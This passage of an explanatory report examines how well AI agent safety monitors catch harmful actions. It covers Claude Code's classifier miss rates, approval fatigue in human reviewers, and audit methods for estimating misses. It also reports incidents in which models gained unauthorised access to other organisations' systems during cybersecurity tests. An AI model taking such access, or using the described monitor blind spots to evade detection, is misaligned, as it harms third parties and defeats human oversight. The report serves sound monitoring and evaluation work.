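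Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two more tests, and the four miss rates differ widely.

| Test cases | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that staff refused or flagged | 52 | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands also shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
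| Attacks supplied by Apollo Research, a safety company | Not given | 7% |

Anthropic improved the classifier over this period, so the later tests are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. But the first two rows describe the same version, and its miss rate was three times as high on real cases as on simulated ones. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks had been 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure does not apply to real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

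Figures from customers are harder to interpret. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false block rate of 0.4%, sessions of 26 harmless actions each would produce the same figure. One Gusto engineer found the blocks he saw reasonable. Reviewing a random sample of blocks and counting how many were correct would be a better test.

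Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded the harm in each session. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This favours auto mode, but users chose which mode to use and may have used the two for different tasks. Each percentage also depends on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged, which could differ between the modes.

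### Approval fatigue

Human approval is the obvious alternative to an automatic monitor. Users approved 93% of permission prompts in the first of Anthropic's two reports and 97% in the later one. Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading, because the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes.

An approval rate alone cannot show how carefully people check for danger. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so a rejection is only weak evidence of careful checking.

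A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The reported totals imply the following breakdown:

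| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance stayed the same as sessions went on.

The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers protecting their own code might be more careful. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that repeated prompts are part of the problem.

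Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

This overlap also shows why employees' reports can make a monitor look better than it is. The classifier blocked 137 (96%) of the 143 commands that testers refused. Someone who knew only about those commands would estimate its miss rate at 4%, when the real rate was 11%. OpenAI's comparison with employee reports could be biased in the same way, though perhaps by a different amount.

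The retailer faces this problem if its staff approve each of the agent's 20 large refunds a day. It could add one invalid refund a day to their queue, with the payment disabled, and count how many the staff reject. If they reject 48 of 60 over two months, their detection rate is 80%, with a plausible range of 68% to 89%. The retailer should also compare the detection rate at the start and end of each shift.

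### An incident that the first search missed

In 2026, Anthropic searched old transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents.

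That search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed set.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude examine the remaining 9.2 million. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

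Finding all four incidents again is a useful but small check. If incidents were independent, a search that detects only 47% of them would still find all four about one time in 20. All four also occurred in tests built by the same partner and had a lot in common, so the search might be worse at finding incidents that arose in other ways.

The first stage also discarded about 472 million transcripts. Anthropic could read a random sample of them to check whether many were relevant. A random sample would probably miss an incident that occurs once in 100 million transcripts, so Anthropic would learn more by sampling heavily from groups where internet access was possible.

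### Reviews by outsiders

Outside reviewers may see evidence that a company does not publish. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models, including tests of the monitoring and its limitations. METR reviewed the part of the report on misalignment, meaning models acting on goals or tendencies their developers did not intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the level of access that the company later described in an announcement about independent evaluators. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

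The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions. Reviewers who only read a company's account can find weaknesses in its argument, but they cannot measure what its monitor misses. METR had deeper access to OpenAI's systems in its exercise there and could estimate coverage itself.

### Visible and hidden failures

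Dofasco could say which kinds of breakout its monitor missed, because a breakout leaves molten steel under the machine whether or not an alarm sounds. It did not report how many of its alarms were false. Many of an agent's harmful actions leave only a few lines in a log, so OpenAI can count its alerts but does not know how many trajectories should have triggered one.

| Monitor | Alarms | False alarms | Misses |
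|---|---|---|---|
| Dofasco's casting machines | Not reported | Not reported | Known by type of operation |
| Dofasco's nozzle test | About 6 in 101 changes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Potato chip fryer | 9 | 1 | 2 of 10 stops |
| OpenAI's coding agents | About 1,000 moderate alerts | Not reported | Unknown |
| Claude Code's classifier | No overall total | 0.4% of harmless actions | 5.7–17%, depending on the test |

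The difference comes from how visible the failures are, and both industries have obvious failures and hidden ones. A factory may not notice a slight defect inside a product until a customer uses it. An agent deleting a database is an obvious failure, and users soon complained about the GPT-4o and Claude quality problems described earlier. The retailer can use complaints to check how well it detects wrongly refused refunds, but it has to search for overpayments itself.

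### Estimating a miss rate

The miss rate is the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor did not flag. A company can estimate it by having people read a random sample of unflagged trajectories:

missed = U × h / m

miss rate = missed / (missed + C)

U is the number of unflagged trajectories, m is the number sampled, h is the number of harmful ones in the sample, and C is the number of flagged trajectories that reviewers confirmed as harmful.

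Suppose the refund agent handles 1.5 million tasks in a month. A monitor flags 15,000, and reviewers confirm errors in 6,000 of them. Auditors read 5,000 of the unflagged tasks and find errors in 20. The monitor therefore missed about 1,485,000 × 20/5,000 = 5,940 errors, so its miss rate is about 50%, or roughly 38% to 60% allowing for chance in the sample. Without the audit, the retailer would have known only about the 6,000 confirmed errors and might have thought the monitor was working well.

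This method is much less useful for rare harms. Suppose the monitor finds 120 confirmed address leaks in the month, and the auditors find none in 5,000 unflagged tasks. By the rule of three, the monitor could still have missed almost 900 leaks, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 88%. To show that the miss rate is at most 20%, the auditors would have to read about 150,000 unflagged tasks without finding a leak, which would cost $450,000.

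If the monitor gives each task a score, the auditors can first read the tasks just below the alarm threshold. Suppose they read 10,000 of these and find 25 leaks. The monitor has then missed 25 of the 145 known leaks, or 17%. This is the minimum miss rate, because the tasks with lower scores may contain more leaks.

Companies can estimate a monitor's miss rate by planting simulated cases, even when real ones are rare. If the retailer plants 100 simulated leaks and the monitor detects 85, the estimated miss rate is 15%, with a plausible range of about 9% to 24%. This estimate applies to real leaks only if they are as hard to detect as the simulated ones. Otherwise the error can be large, as in Anthropic's early tests, where the miss rate on simulated data leaks was a third of the rate on real dangerous actions.

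For outsiders to estimate a monitor's miss rate, a report should contain:

- the number of trajectories the agents produced, the number the monitor read, and what it left out;
- the number of alarms at each severity level, and how many of them reviewers confirmed;
- the number of unflagged trajectories that people read, how they chose them, and how many were harmful;
- the number of planted cases, who designed them, how many the monitor caught, and whether its developers had already seen them;
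- the dates of the tests and the versions of the agent and the monitor.

The report should also define "harmful trajectory" and specify whether each alarm refers to an action, a session or a task. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether two companies' figures measure the same thing.

Companies may worry that publishing miss rates would help attackers avoid detection. A breakdown by type of attack could help them more than an overall rate, which reveals little. A company could publish the overall rate and let an outside reviewer check the breakdown, provided the reviewer can independently draw the sample of unflagged trajectories.
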